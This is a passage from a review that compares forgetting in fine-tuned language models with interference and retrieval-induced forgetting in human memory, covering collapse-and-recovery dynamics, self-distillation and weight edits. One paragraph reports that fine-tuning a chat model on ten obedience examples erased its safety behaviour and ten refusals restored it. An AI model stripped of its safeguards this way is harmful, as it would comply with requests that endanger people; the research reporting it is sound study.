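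The product of the two terms has much the same form as Osgood's rules. If the new town is in Italy, the answer term raises Italy's logit, so learning the new fact strengthens the old one, that Milan is in Italy. If the new answer is different but has a similar output vector, part of the update still raises Italy's logit. The effect scales with the overlap between keys and disappears when there is no overlap, as Gibson and Hamilton found with unrelated figures. Kaplan and colleagues varied the type of answer but not its similarity to the old one, so they did not test this part of the comparison. Placing all the invented towns in Italy would test it directly.

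With thousands of new facts, the pushes go in many directions and partly cancel, like the random weight updates described earlier. Ten thousand equal pushes typically add up to only about 100 times one push, the square root of their number. When the pushes differ in size, their squares add instead. The quantity that matters is therefore the sum of the squared overlaps,

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} (k_{\text{new},j} \cdot k_{\text{old}})^2$$

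where $M$ is the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues treat the output vectors as pointing in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, so the typical push on a logit is about $\eta\sqrt{S/d}$. The model forgets the old fact when the accumulated push exceeds its margin $m$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely as $\sqrt{S}$ grows relative to the margin. An illustration in which every new key has the same overlap with the old one shows how the number of facts and their overlap combine.

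| New facts | Overlap of each with the old fact | $S$ | $\sqrt{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 50 |

The formula does not fit the measured similarities, although it offers a way that a model could learn a very large number of facts about codes with little damage. In the formula, cutting the overlap to a tenth offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of facts. Learning a million codes caused a loss of at most 4 points, while learning 10,000 invented names caused a loss of 10.3. For $\sqrt{S}$ to be smaller for the codes, each code's overlap would have to be less than a tenth of an invented name's. But the codes' measured similarity to real cities was 0.45, well over half the names' similarity of 0.71.

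Much of that similarity may come from a component that nearly all the model's internal states share, which would not help distinguish one subject from another. If so, the overlap relevant to forgetting would be smaller than the measured figure, especially for the codes. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. At 10,000 facts, it correctly ranks all four kinds of name by how much forgetting they cause.

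The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer. In the experiment, many towns had the same country as their answer, and pushes toward the same country can add up instead of cancelling. Kaplan and colleagues argue that repeated answers make the total larger but do not change how it depends on overlap.

The formula also predicts that facts with smaller margins should be easier to lose. Results from the two larger models in the main experiment fit this. Learning unknown facts lowered their accuracy on held-out highly known facts by 11–12 points, and on facts they had answered correctly only under some prompts by 18–19 points. Facts with small margins are likely to be answered inconsistently across prompts, though consistency and margin are not the same thing.

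### Preventing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues also used a method called self-distillation to teach the new facts with much less forgetting. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty when its probabilities differed from the copy's. In the main experiment, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning.

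Smaller changes to the weights could have explained this, so the researchers limited those changes directly. With 10,000 invented towns and a penalty for moving the weights away from an earlier copy, the loss was still about 10 points, much the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. A stronger penalty reduced the loss only when it also stopped the model from learning the new facts.

In the same setting, Kaplan and colleagues applied the self-distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability at each position. The loss fell to about 3 points, compared with about 10 when the penalty applied to 76 random tokens. Protecting old facts therefore seems to require keeping the relative probabilities of plausible answers stable, and a general limit on how far the weights move is a poor way to do that. This fits the formula, in which the damage is a change in the logits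 of competing answers. But it doesn't rule out a selective guessing habit, because the same penalty would also limit changes in how the model answers unfamiliar questions.

To see whether the damage was accompanied by changes inside the model, Kaplan and colleagues recorded its internal state in a middle layer, at the last token of each held-out subject's name. They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity to the same state before fine-tuning. Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch in every condition they compared, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed near 5% when the new facts were about codes, but reached about 11% when they were about invented towns. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5% even for the towns.

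The additional drift therefore appeared only in the one condition of the three with heavy forgetting. It might cause the forgetting or merely accompany it. Similarities between pairs of the old subjects' states changed by an average of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation, so the states did not all move together. The old subjects' states also became less similar to the states for the invented towns, by about 0.09, so the model was not simply merging old places with new ones.

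This movement complicates the explanation because the formula assumes that keys stay fixed while new facts are added to the grid. If Milan's key also moves, it may no longer match the entry that training stored for Milan, even if that entry is unchanged. Some forgetting could then come from the changed key, and some from new facts that push the answer toward another country.

### Why a new subject does less harm in people

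In human experiments, new pairs with unrelated cues usually do little damage. Osgood describes an experiment by Bugelski in which people learned ten pairs of nonsense syllables, such as toc–nem, and then three further lists. People did markedly worse on relearning the first list when the later lists gave the old cues new answers, such as toc–rul, but continued to improve when both cue and answer were new, as in cos–rul. Yet when the Qwen model learned facts about a million new subjects, its score on old facts fell by 39 points.

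Gibson's experiment partly explains this difference by showing that a new cue can harm an old memory if it looks like the old cue. Bergadena is new to the model but not unrelated to subjects it already knows. The random codes, which did little harm, are more like Bugelski's unrelated cues. Still, people who learn where an unfamiliar village is don't usually become less sure where Milan is, even if the village has an Italian-sounding name. If the two-system explanation is right, the hippocampus helps by storing similar experiences in patterns that overlap less.

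The experiments also differ in scale. Bugelski's lists had ten pairs each, whereas the model's accuracy fell by about 10 points after training on 10,000 invented towns, so a single new fact does very little damage to a language model. The early networks were far more fragile, since learning 17 new sums was enough to erase 17 old ones.

The finding that overlap causes damage does not show whether a model loses the old facts or only access to them, and Kaplan and colleagues leave both possibilities open. As in the earlier example of the simple memory, the new facts could leave Milan's original entry in place and only push Greece above Italy. But training also lowers Italy's logit whenever the model wrongly guesses Italy for a new town. Many such changes, which vary from one old city to the next, could remove Italy's lead over every other country, including those that never appeared in the new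 data.

Whether a new fact affects mainly one old fact or many in the same way depends on how evenly the overlap is distributed. If an invented town overlaps much more with Milan than with Madrid or Warsaw, learning it will mainly affect Milan. If it overlaps about equally with all three, learning it will change their logits in nearly the same way, and learning thousands of such towns could shift the logits of every old city together by a large amount.

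## A shift that hides many old facts at once

If learning about invented towns shifts every old city's logits together, a model could get Milan, Madrid and Warsaw all wrong while still retaining everything that distinguishes one city from another. In 1968 the psychologists Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser similarly suggested that people forget the answers from one list after learning a second because they suppress the first list's answers as a set, and that the answers come back when the suppression lifts.

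### Suppressing a whole list of answers

Melton and Irwin described unlearning as weakening one link between a cue and an answer at a time. According to *Interference and Forgetting*, suppressing a whole set of answers would help people learn a second list even if it shared no cues with the first. Suppression could therefore hide old answers that the new material never contradicted, as when a model learns about invented towns and then gets facts about Milan wrong.

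Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, describe a 1964 experiment by McGovern that fits this idea. People learned eight pairs perfectly and then studied a second list 15 times. In the final test they saw the first-list cues and had to guess if they were unsure. When McGovern counted only answers given to the right cue, people did better if the second list had used new cues. When McGovern instead counted every first-list answer, whichever cue it was given to, people did best in the two conditions whose second list reused the old answers, even though one of these had paired them with the wrong old cues.

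So people had more trouble producing answers that the second list left out, as Postman and colleagues' idea predicts. But Mensink and Raaijmakers can explain most of this pattern without suppression. An answer in both lists leaves two memories, so people have two chances to find it.

### Do the old answers return with time?

If suppression hides the old answers, people should recall more of them once it lifts, without studying them again. Postman and colleagues had people learn three lists that paired the same cues with different answers. People studied the first list six times and the other two four times each. Either 2 or 20 minutes later, they were asked for all the answers to each cue. After 20 minutes, people recalled more first-list answers than after 2 minutes, about as many second-list answers and fewer third-list answers.

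*Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* reports that Underwood and Briggs both found less retroactive interference after a day or two than on an immediate test. In other words, the gap in recall between people who had learned a second list and a control group was smaller after the delay. Such a gap can shrink simply because the control group forgets, so a rise in the number of old answers people recall, called absolute recovery, is stronger evidence of recovery.

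Koppenaal concluded in 1963 that absolute recovery did not occur when people gave both answers to each cue, and a review by Postman and colleagues found it only in specific circumstances. Mensink and Raaijmakers write that these results left the evidence looking "rather shaky", whereas *Interference and Forgetting* calls the support for unlearning and recovery "unambiguous". Underwood suggested in 1948 that ordinary forgetting continues during the delay and can outweigh a real recovery. Competing answers from before the first list may also recover at the same time and hide the recovery of first-list answers.

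Mensink and Raaijmakers found a further reason in a mathematical model of memory that has no suppression or unlearning. They assume that a memory includes part of the mental context in which a person formed it. This context drifts over time, and a person is more likely to find a memory if its context matches the current one better than those of competing memories do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that just after the second list the current context matches second-list memories at 0.8 and first-list memories at 0.4. If nothing else competes, a search finds the first-list memory a third of the time. If the matches later fall to 0.3 and 0.25, the search finds it 45% of the time. But a poor match also makes it harder to reconstruct the answer from the memory. In their model, recall of the first list could therefore dip before it rose, and an experimenter who tested at the wrong two moments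 would see no recovery.

On balance, Mensink and Raaijmakers consider the evidence for spontaneous recovery quite strong. It also occurs with pictures. Windschitl (1996) describes a 1991 experiment by Chandler in which looking at similar nature scenes impaired people's memory for earlier ones, but the memory recovered within 48 hours. The cause of recovery is less clear. People may stop suppressing a set of answers, but a drifting context could also produce it.

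### A model that recovers without seeing the old facts

Palit and colleagues observed a language model recover its recall of old facts through more training on new ones. They first trained a small transformer on 4,000 invented people until it recalled every fact about them. Each person had six attributes, such as an employer and a birthplace. The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two equal sets. Half of the people had answers only from the first set, and the rest had answers only from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second set.

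Recall of old facts with first-half answers fell to 12% within about 50 updates, before the model had learned half of the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the people in those facts never reappeared in the training data, and finally declined slowly. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Recall of old facts with second-half answers barely fell during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of all the old facts declined slowly, without a collapse.

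The first network had only attention layers. The researchers repeated the experiment with a network that also had feed-forward layers, which is closer to an ordinary language model. The table covers the old facts whose answers never appeared in the new data.

| | Attention layers only | Attention and feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the lowest point | 12% | 53% |
| Correct answer ranked first within its own half | 86% | 97% |
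| Recall after subtracting the shared shift | nearly perfect | 99% |
| Recall after 1,200 updates, without subtraction | 29% | 73% |

The second row shows that for most old facts, the correct answer still outranked the other answers from its own half. In the Milan example, Italy would still rank above Spain but below Greece and Poland. For the third row, the researchers subtracted the average change in logits, as described earlier, which removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. When they instead kept only the average change, recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower. So changes specific to each fact also contributed to the collapse. The shared shift weakened the correct answers, and these changes pushed some of them below their competitors.

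### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler memory, made of two grids of weights with a normalization step between them. They found that three conditions were necessary.

| Condition | Example in a language model | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys have a part in common | Questions about employers have similar wording | Slow forgetting only |
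| New answers are concentrated in one region | All the invented towns are in Greece or Poland | Slow forgetting only |
| The network normalizes its internal states | Every transformer block does this | Collapse without recovery |

They write the key of fact $i$ as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction that belongs to this fact alone, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the keys have in common. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$.

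The first grid of weights, $W_1$, turns each key into an internal state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. As the memory learns new facts, the state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $t$ is training time, $n$ is the number of new facts and $k_b$ is the key of new fact $b$. The error $\delta_b$ is the direction in which moving that fact's state would increase the loss fastest, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of these errors. The approximation replaces every overlap with $\alpha$, which makes the right-hand side the same for every old fact $a$, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed.

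This shift is large only if the errors push the model in the same direction. Before fine-tuning, the model's guesses about new people are spread over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in the second half. Every error therefore includes a push toward the second half, while the parts specific to each person's answer mostly cancel. Ten thousand equal pushes add up to 10,000 times one push if they share a direction, but only about 100 times one push if their directions are random. When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but the movement favoured the new answers only a tenth as much.

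The equation also explains why recall collapses before the model has learned many new facts. The error on one new fact affects that fact's state with weight $1/n$, while the part the errors share affects every state with weight $\alpha$. In the simple memory, $n$ was 128 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the shared part had 64 times the weight. The memory quickly learned which half the new answers were in, but slowly learned which answer belonged to which fact.

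### Why normalization withdraws the shift

Normalization rescales each internal state to a fixed length before the second grid of weights converts it into logits. If a state grows in the shared direction, rescaling shrinks the part that identifies the particular fact. For example, if the specific part has length 1 and the shared part grows from 0 to 3, rescaling the state to a total length of 1 leaves the specific part with a length of $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or about 0.32, instead of 1.

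Early in training, this shrinking helps the model with the new facts, because the specific parts of their states point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the facts, those parts point to the right answers and shrinking them does harm, so training reduces the shift. This also helps the old facts, because the same weights produce their states.

Palit and colleagues derived an equation for the length of the shift, $s$, by assuming that all the new facts' states have the same shared and specific lengths:

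$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the specific part. The shared margin, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, averaged over the new facts. The individual margin, $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$, measures the same thing for the specific parts.

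The shift grows when the expression in brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At the start $s$ is zero, so only the shared margin matters, and it is positive because the new answers are all in one half. Take $\sigma = 1$ and suppose the shift has reached $s = 2$. While the specific parts are still wrong, the margins might be 0.2 and −1, so the bracket is 2.2 and the shift keeps growing. After the model has learned the facts, the margins might be 0 and 1, so the bracket is −2 and the shift shrinks.

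Without normalization, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term that reverses the shift. As this predicts, the old facts in the simple memory never recovered when the researchers removed the normalization step. A fuller version of the equation, which doesn't assume equal lengths, predicted the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

If this explanation is right, the collapse should end at a certain stage of learning, not after a certain number of updates. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per update in the attention-only network. The low point in recall of the old facts varied from update 34 to update 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That stage depends on the number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the network had learned 89% of the new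 facts before recall of the old ones began to recover. In the simple memory, the shift always peaked when the individual margin turned positive, regardless of the number of facts.

Recovery is incomplete for three reasons. Training reverses the shift more slowly as the model's errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. The second grid of weights also learns to favour the new answers and never unlearns this. Freezing that grid raised the recovered accuracy in the simple memory from 56% to 61%. Finally, changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, and nothing reverses them. When the simple memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact. This slower damage therefore follows the fact-by-fact overlap described earlier.

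Preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update to the first grid, the simple memory still learned the new facts, and recall of the old ones did not collapse. But after 5,000 updates it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% under ordinary training. Replay reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Including 16 of the 128 old facts in the training data raised recall of the others from 17% to 50% at the lowest point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end.

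### Removing the shift from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues designed the data for these small networks to meet the three conditions. They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text, on 422 facts such as where a company has its headquarters. The model answered 87% of them correctly before fine-tuning. The new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities, countries and languages in some runs, and about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know in others. None of the new answers began with the same token as any of the old answers.

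Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%. For 47 of the 54 facts the model had got wrong, it had already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, but had continued the sentence with something that was not an answer. The new documents taught it to give an answer at that point, and all the early gains came from those 47 facts. A change that affects many facts at once can therefore improve recall as well as impair it.

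With the invented people, recall then collapsed to 28% after 80 updates, recovered to 38% by update 400 as the model learned the new facts, and later declined again. With four times as many invented people, recall fell further and stayed low for longer. With the real products, it fell more gradually and never recovered.

The old questions varied too much in wording for the researchers to average the logits, so they edited the weights. The total change in a grid of weights since the start of fine-tuning, $\Delta W$, is a sum of simple pieces,

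$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and adds one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\lambda_i$. If all the new facts shift the output in the same direction, that shift should dominate the strongest piece. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest piece from each of 112 grids. That piece made up about 15% of a typical change, measured by the sum of the squared weight changes. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size.

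| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled | Strongest piece removed | Random piece removed | New facts recalled, before and after removing the strongest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% → 66% |

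Removing the strongest piece restored most of the lost recall, and removing a random piece had no effect. The edit adds no information about the old facts beyond what was in the weights before and after fine-tuning. But it also removes some of the new learning, so it might just return the model to an earlier stage of training, when it recalled more of the old facts. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with earlier copies that had learned equally many new facts. In the runs with real products, the edited model and the earlier copy both recalled 34% of the new facts, but the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the earlier copy 73%. The unedited model did not combine 34% recall of new facts with 88% recall of old ones at any stage of training.

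The difference between people and products probably comes from what the names reveal. An invented name says nothing about which company employs the person. Once the model has learned which answers are possible, the shared direction can't help it choose between them, and the shared margin falls to nearly zero. But a car model's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction continues to help with the products. In the equation for the shift, the bracket reaches zero at

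$$s = \sigma\,\frac{\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}}{\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}}$$

so the shift does not disappear as long as the shared margin stays positive. The products and the invented people also differ in other ways, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, so this explanation needs further tests.

Real fine-tuning data is usually more like the products, because real names often hint at the answer, so recovery during training may be rare in practice. Real data also tends to reuse answers that belong to old facts, and in the small networks this made recall decline slowly instead of collapsing. Still, the edit brought back many old facts that further training did not, so a steady decline in recall doesn't prove that the facts are gone.

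### Other changes that affect many facts

A model can also lose access to many facts at once if it loses the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this ability task alignment. They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates, and later rose only to about 20%.

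Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from every stage of training, retrained each on questions about half of the people in the old facts, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates of the new training scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end scored 96%. A model that had lost the facts about the test people should have scored near zero, because the retraining questions were about other people. The retraining must have restored something that questions about all these people have in common.

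The first 150 updates changed the weights within nearly the same set of directions as the original training on questions, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that these updates had undone that training. When they froze the layers nearest the input, the model ended with 44% accuracy on the old task, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 22% with the other methods they tried. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift toward the new answers may be one form of lost task alignment.

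Behaviour other than factual recall can return in the same way. Zheng and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 2 7B on ten examples that encouraged complete obedience, and its score on a safety test dropped from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%. They also trained a Llama 3 model on eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while it learned later ones.

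Fine-tuning may also change which task a model infers from a prompt. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) attributes some forgetting to this change. After fine-tuning on one task, a model may treat other prompts as examples of that task and fail to use an ability it still has. Palit and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, which would mean that those capabilities survived the fine-tuning.

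The weakened attention to people's names that Dang and colleagues observed could also affect many facts at once. To test whether changes in attention cause errors, they added a training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. The model then made far fewer errors on the affected kind of question and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell even further with the penalty, so weaker attention to names can't fully explain the errors. Dang and colleagues note that training on known facts normally strengthens attention to names, and that the penalty prevented this too.

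Adding known facts at the end of training helped partly because of the timing. When these facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model answered known questions almost as accurately as a model trained entirely on known facts, and more accurately than one trained on the same mixture in random order. Even 5% clearly improved accuracy over the random order. Accuracy also improved on kinds of question that the late facts did not cover, so the gain did not come only from practice on the kinds of fact the model had just seen.

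The damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained one model on reasoning questions about unknown people and another on questions about known people. The model trained on unknown people scored about 26 points lower on the same type of question. On other questions with similar wording, it scored 19 points lower if the meaning was the same and 17 points lower if it was different. When the wording was different, the corresponding losses were only 7 and 6 points. In Palit and colleagues' terms, shared wording may supply part of the direction that all the keys have in common.

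However, attention to the wrong words had little to do with the collapse in the networks that Palit and colleagues trained. They reset one group of weights at a time to its values from before fine-tuning and measured how much of the shared shift disappeared. Resetting the weights that direct attention removed 11% of the shift in the attention-only network and 3% in the network with feed-forward layers. Most of the shift came from the weights that determine what information a layer adds. Dang and colleagues measured attention after three passes through the data, and different changes may have become important by then. In Palit and colleagues' networks, the weights that direct attention also contributed somewhat more after the recovery than during the collapse.

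### What brings the old answers back

The shift in a model resembles the suppression that Postman and colleagues proposed in people. It affects a whole group of answers, including some that the new material never contradicts, but it largely spares answers that the new material reuses, as McGovern found in people. Hiding the old answers can also make the new ones easier to learn, because suppression would keep old answers from intruding while people practise the second list, and the shift moves a model's guesses toward the right group.

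The evidence for a common cause is stronger in models than in people. Researchers can subtract the shift and restore recall of the old facts, whereas psychologists must infer suppression from which answers people give and when. Mensink and Raaijmakers reproduced the main results on people without assuming any suppression.

People recover old answers over time, even while doing something unrelated. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a fine-tuned model that answers "Greece" for Milan today will give the same answer to the same prompt after a year in storage. The old answer can return only through further training, an edit to the weights or a different prompt. If people recover because their mental context drifts, the closest equivalent for a model is a change of prompt.

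Further practice on the new material also has opposite effects in people and models. Barnes and Underwood found that people recalled fewer and fewer first-list answers as they practised the second list. During the recovery phase in Palit and colleagues' experiments, more training on the new facts improved the models' recall of the old ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Barnes and Underwood gave old cues new answers, while Palit and colleagues trained the models on facts about new people. A closer comparison would be to train a model on new answers for the same people, or to have human participants practise a long second list with new cues and answers from a single category.

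As people recover first-list answers, those answers compete with the second list, and proactive interference grows. By contrast, the models' recall of new facts was still improving while the old facts recovered, because the shift shrinks only once it has begun to hinder recall of the new facts.

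## Forgetting caused by practising related facts

Practising some facts can weaken people's memory of related ones. After studying a list of fruits, someone who repeatedly recalls "orange" will find "banana" harder to recall. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. It differs from interference between lists because the person learns no new answers. Fine-tuning data often includes facts the model already knows. If models have a similar weakness, training on those facts could damage their recall of related ones.

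### The retrieval-practice experiment

In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had 36 students study pairs such as "Fruit Orange" for five seconds each. The pairs covered eight categories of six words each. The students then practised half of the words from half of the categories. They saw a category name with the first two letters of a word, such as "Fruit Or", and had ten seconds to recall the word. Each practised word came up three times. After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, the students took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and wrote down all the words they remembered from it.

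Half of the categories contained common examples, such as orange for fruit, and half contained less common ones, such as hickory for tree.

| Words | Common examples recalled | Less common examples recalled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 81.0% | 66.2% | 73.6% |
| Unpractised, from a practised category | 40.3% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| From an unpractised category | 56.0% | 41.0% | 48.4% |

The last two rows show the forgetting. Students studied both sets of words equally and practised neither, but their recall was 11 percentage points lower for words from categories in which they had practised other words.

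Response competition could explain that much. In many theories of memory, the chance of recalling a word depends on its share of the total strength of everything linked to the cue:

$$P(\text{banana} \mid \text{fruit}) = \frac{s_{\text{banana}}}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Practising "orange" raises the total, so banana's share falls. But in the experiment, common words lost 28% of their baseline recall and less common ones only 15%, which is hard to explain with this rule. Suppose one category has six common words, each with a strength of 2, and another has six less common words, each with a strength of 1. If practice adds 1 to three words in each category, an unpractised common word's share falls by a fifth, from 2/12 to 2/15, and an unpractised less common word's share falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. If practice doubles the strength of those three words instead, both shares fall by a third.

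During the test, the students also tended to write down practised words first, which might have blocked their recall of the others. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues cued each word separately to control the order, and the forgetting remained. In a third, even practising strong competitors from the same category caused little forgetting of less common words.

### The case for suppression

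Anderson and colleagues proposed that people suppress competing memories to recall the one they want, an explanation psychologists call inhibition. The cue "Fruit Or" brings banana to mind as well as orange, so the person suppresses banana, and it stays harder to recall afterwards. Under this explanation, common examples are forgotten more because they come to mind more readily.

If practice suppresses the memory of banana itself, banana should also be harder to recall from a cue other than "fruit". Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, tested this with overlapping categories. People studied blood and tomato as red things, and radish and cracker as foods. Practising "red–blood" made radish harder to recall as a food, even though people had practised no foods. A radish is also red, so it could have come to mind during practice and been suppressed.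 Competition has difficulty explaining this result, because practising blood as a red thing shouldn't make it compete with radish when the cue is "food".

Suppression should also require an attempt at recall. In 1999 Ciranni and Shimamura had people study some pairs again instead of recalling them. This strengthened those pairs as much as retrieval practice did, but did not make people forget related ones. In other experiments, people tried to complete cues that had no answer, such as a fruit beginning with "wo". They forgot related words even though they had recalled nothing that could compete with those words.

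### Competition and context

Other psychologists dispute both the findings and what they imply. In *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition* (2012), Raaijmakers and Jakab had people recall the category from the word, as in "?–peach". Only one category fits, so other fruits should not compete and people should have no reason to suppress them. People still forgot the other fruits, although an earlier experiment that also gave the first letters of the category had found no forgetting. In a review, *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), Raaijmakers and Jakab argued that standard competition theories can explain the results others had credited to inhibition.

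Even the absence of forgetting after restudy may be explainable without inhibition. *Retrieval-induced forgetting in recall* (2013) reproduced this absence in simulations of a competition model. As the simulations predicted, restudy did cause forgetting in people when the procedure emphasised the words' context or increased the number of competitors.

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, proposed that people forget words like banana because they search their memory of the wrong session. Switching from study to recall practice changes a person's mental context. At the test, the name of a practised category brings back the practice session, which did not include banana. The name of an unpractised category can only bring back the study session, which included all of its words. Restudy normally does no harm because it doesn't change the context.

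To test this, they changed the context before restudy by asking people to imagine their parents' house and sketch its layout. Restudy then did cause forgetting. In a repeat of the experiment, people recalled 54% of the related words and 63% of the baseline words. When the test came right after questions about the original study session, the difference almost disappeared (56% and 57%).

They also tested 164 people with ordinary retrieval practice, showing one video clip with each category during study and another during practice. People forgot related words when the test showed the practice clip, but when it showed the study clip, the deficit was small and statistically unreliable. If practice had suppressed the words themselves, changing the clip should not have helped. Some suppression may still have occurred, because the deficit did not disappear entirely.

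The restudy result is less certain. Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2016), in *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, concluded that changing the context between study and restudy is not enough to cause forgetting. This challenges the first part of the context explanation, but not the finding that the right context at the test can restore recall.

Experiments with new cues also gave conflicting results. Saunders and MacLeod found forgetting under new cues after people read stories (*Can inhibition resolve retrieval competition through the control of spreading activation?*). Camp, Pecher and Schmidt found none in four experiments (*No retrieval-induced forgetting using item-specific independent cues*). In *Less we forget*, people practised birds of one kind, such as birds of prey, and then had trouble recalling pet birds when the cue was "bird". Naming the two kinds at the test removed the forgetting,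 much as the hint about indoor games restored recall in 1972.

When people forget a word under a new cue, the old cue may still be responsible. A person who sees "monkey" as a cue for banana might also think of fruit, which would make orange compete with banana again. The psychologist Michael Anderson has replied that an extra cue should help people recall the word, and so hide forgetting rather than cause it.

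### What the combined evidence supports

In *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 512 samples from 143 papers. They measured forgetting as $g$, the difference in recall between baseline and related items divided by the standard deviation. The average $g$ was 0.35, which is small to moderate.

The forgetting effect averaged 0.50 when people could recall practised items first and 0.22 when the experimenter prevented this. In studies that used retrieval practice, those effects correspond to about 11 and 5 percentage points. Competition or suppression during the test may therefore account for around half of the forgetting in a typical experiment that doesn't control recall order, but some of it occurs before the test.

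| Condition | Inhibition predicts | Simple competition predicts | Average forgetting ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cue at the test | Forgetting | None | 0.16 |
| Restudy instead of recall | None | Forgetting | 0.07, not reliable |
| Recalling the category from the word | None | Forgetting | 0.37, but studies disagree |
| Trying to complete an impossible cue | Forgetting | Little | 0.28 |
| Common related words | More forgetting | No more than for less common words | 0.51 |
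| Less common related words | Less forgetting | At least as much as for common words | 0.18 |

Most of these results favour inhibition over simple competition, but they are weaker evidence against an explanation based on a change of context. Trying to recall a fruit beginning with "wo" could change a person's mental context even if the attempt fails, while restudy might not. The new-cue result is the hardest for competition to explain, but the effect is small and might partly reflect people silently using the old cue.

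The difference in forgetting between common and less common words is also uncertain. It came from 12 samples, only four of which controlled the order of recall. In those four, forgetting was 0.49 for common words and zero for less common ones. Jonker and colleagues note that a 2001 study failed to reproduce the difference. In a 2009 experiment, words that people had studied more often were forgotten no more than others, although they should have competed more strongly during practice.

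Competition also implies that people should forget more of the unpractised items when practice strengthens the practised ones more. Murayama and colleagues found this relationship across studies that did not control the order of recall, but not across those that did. Raaijmakers (2016) questioned whether such comparisons can distinguish between the theories. The Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* attributes part of the problem to scoring answers as right or wrong, which is too coarse to reveal the predicted correlation. A word that someone already recalls reliably can become stronger in memory without improving the score.

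All three explanations allow the unpractised words to remain in memory. Inhibition comes closest to damaged storage, because it weakens the memory itself and not just its connection to one cue. Competition and a change of context affect only access to the memory.

### How training pushes rival answers down

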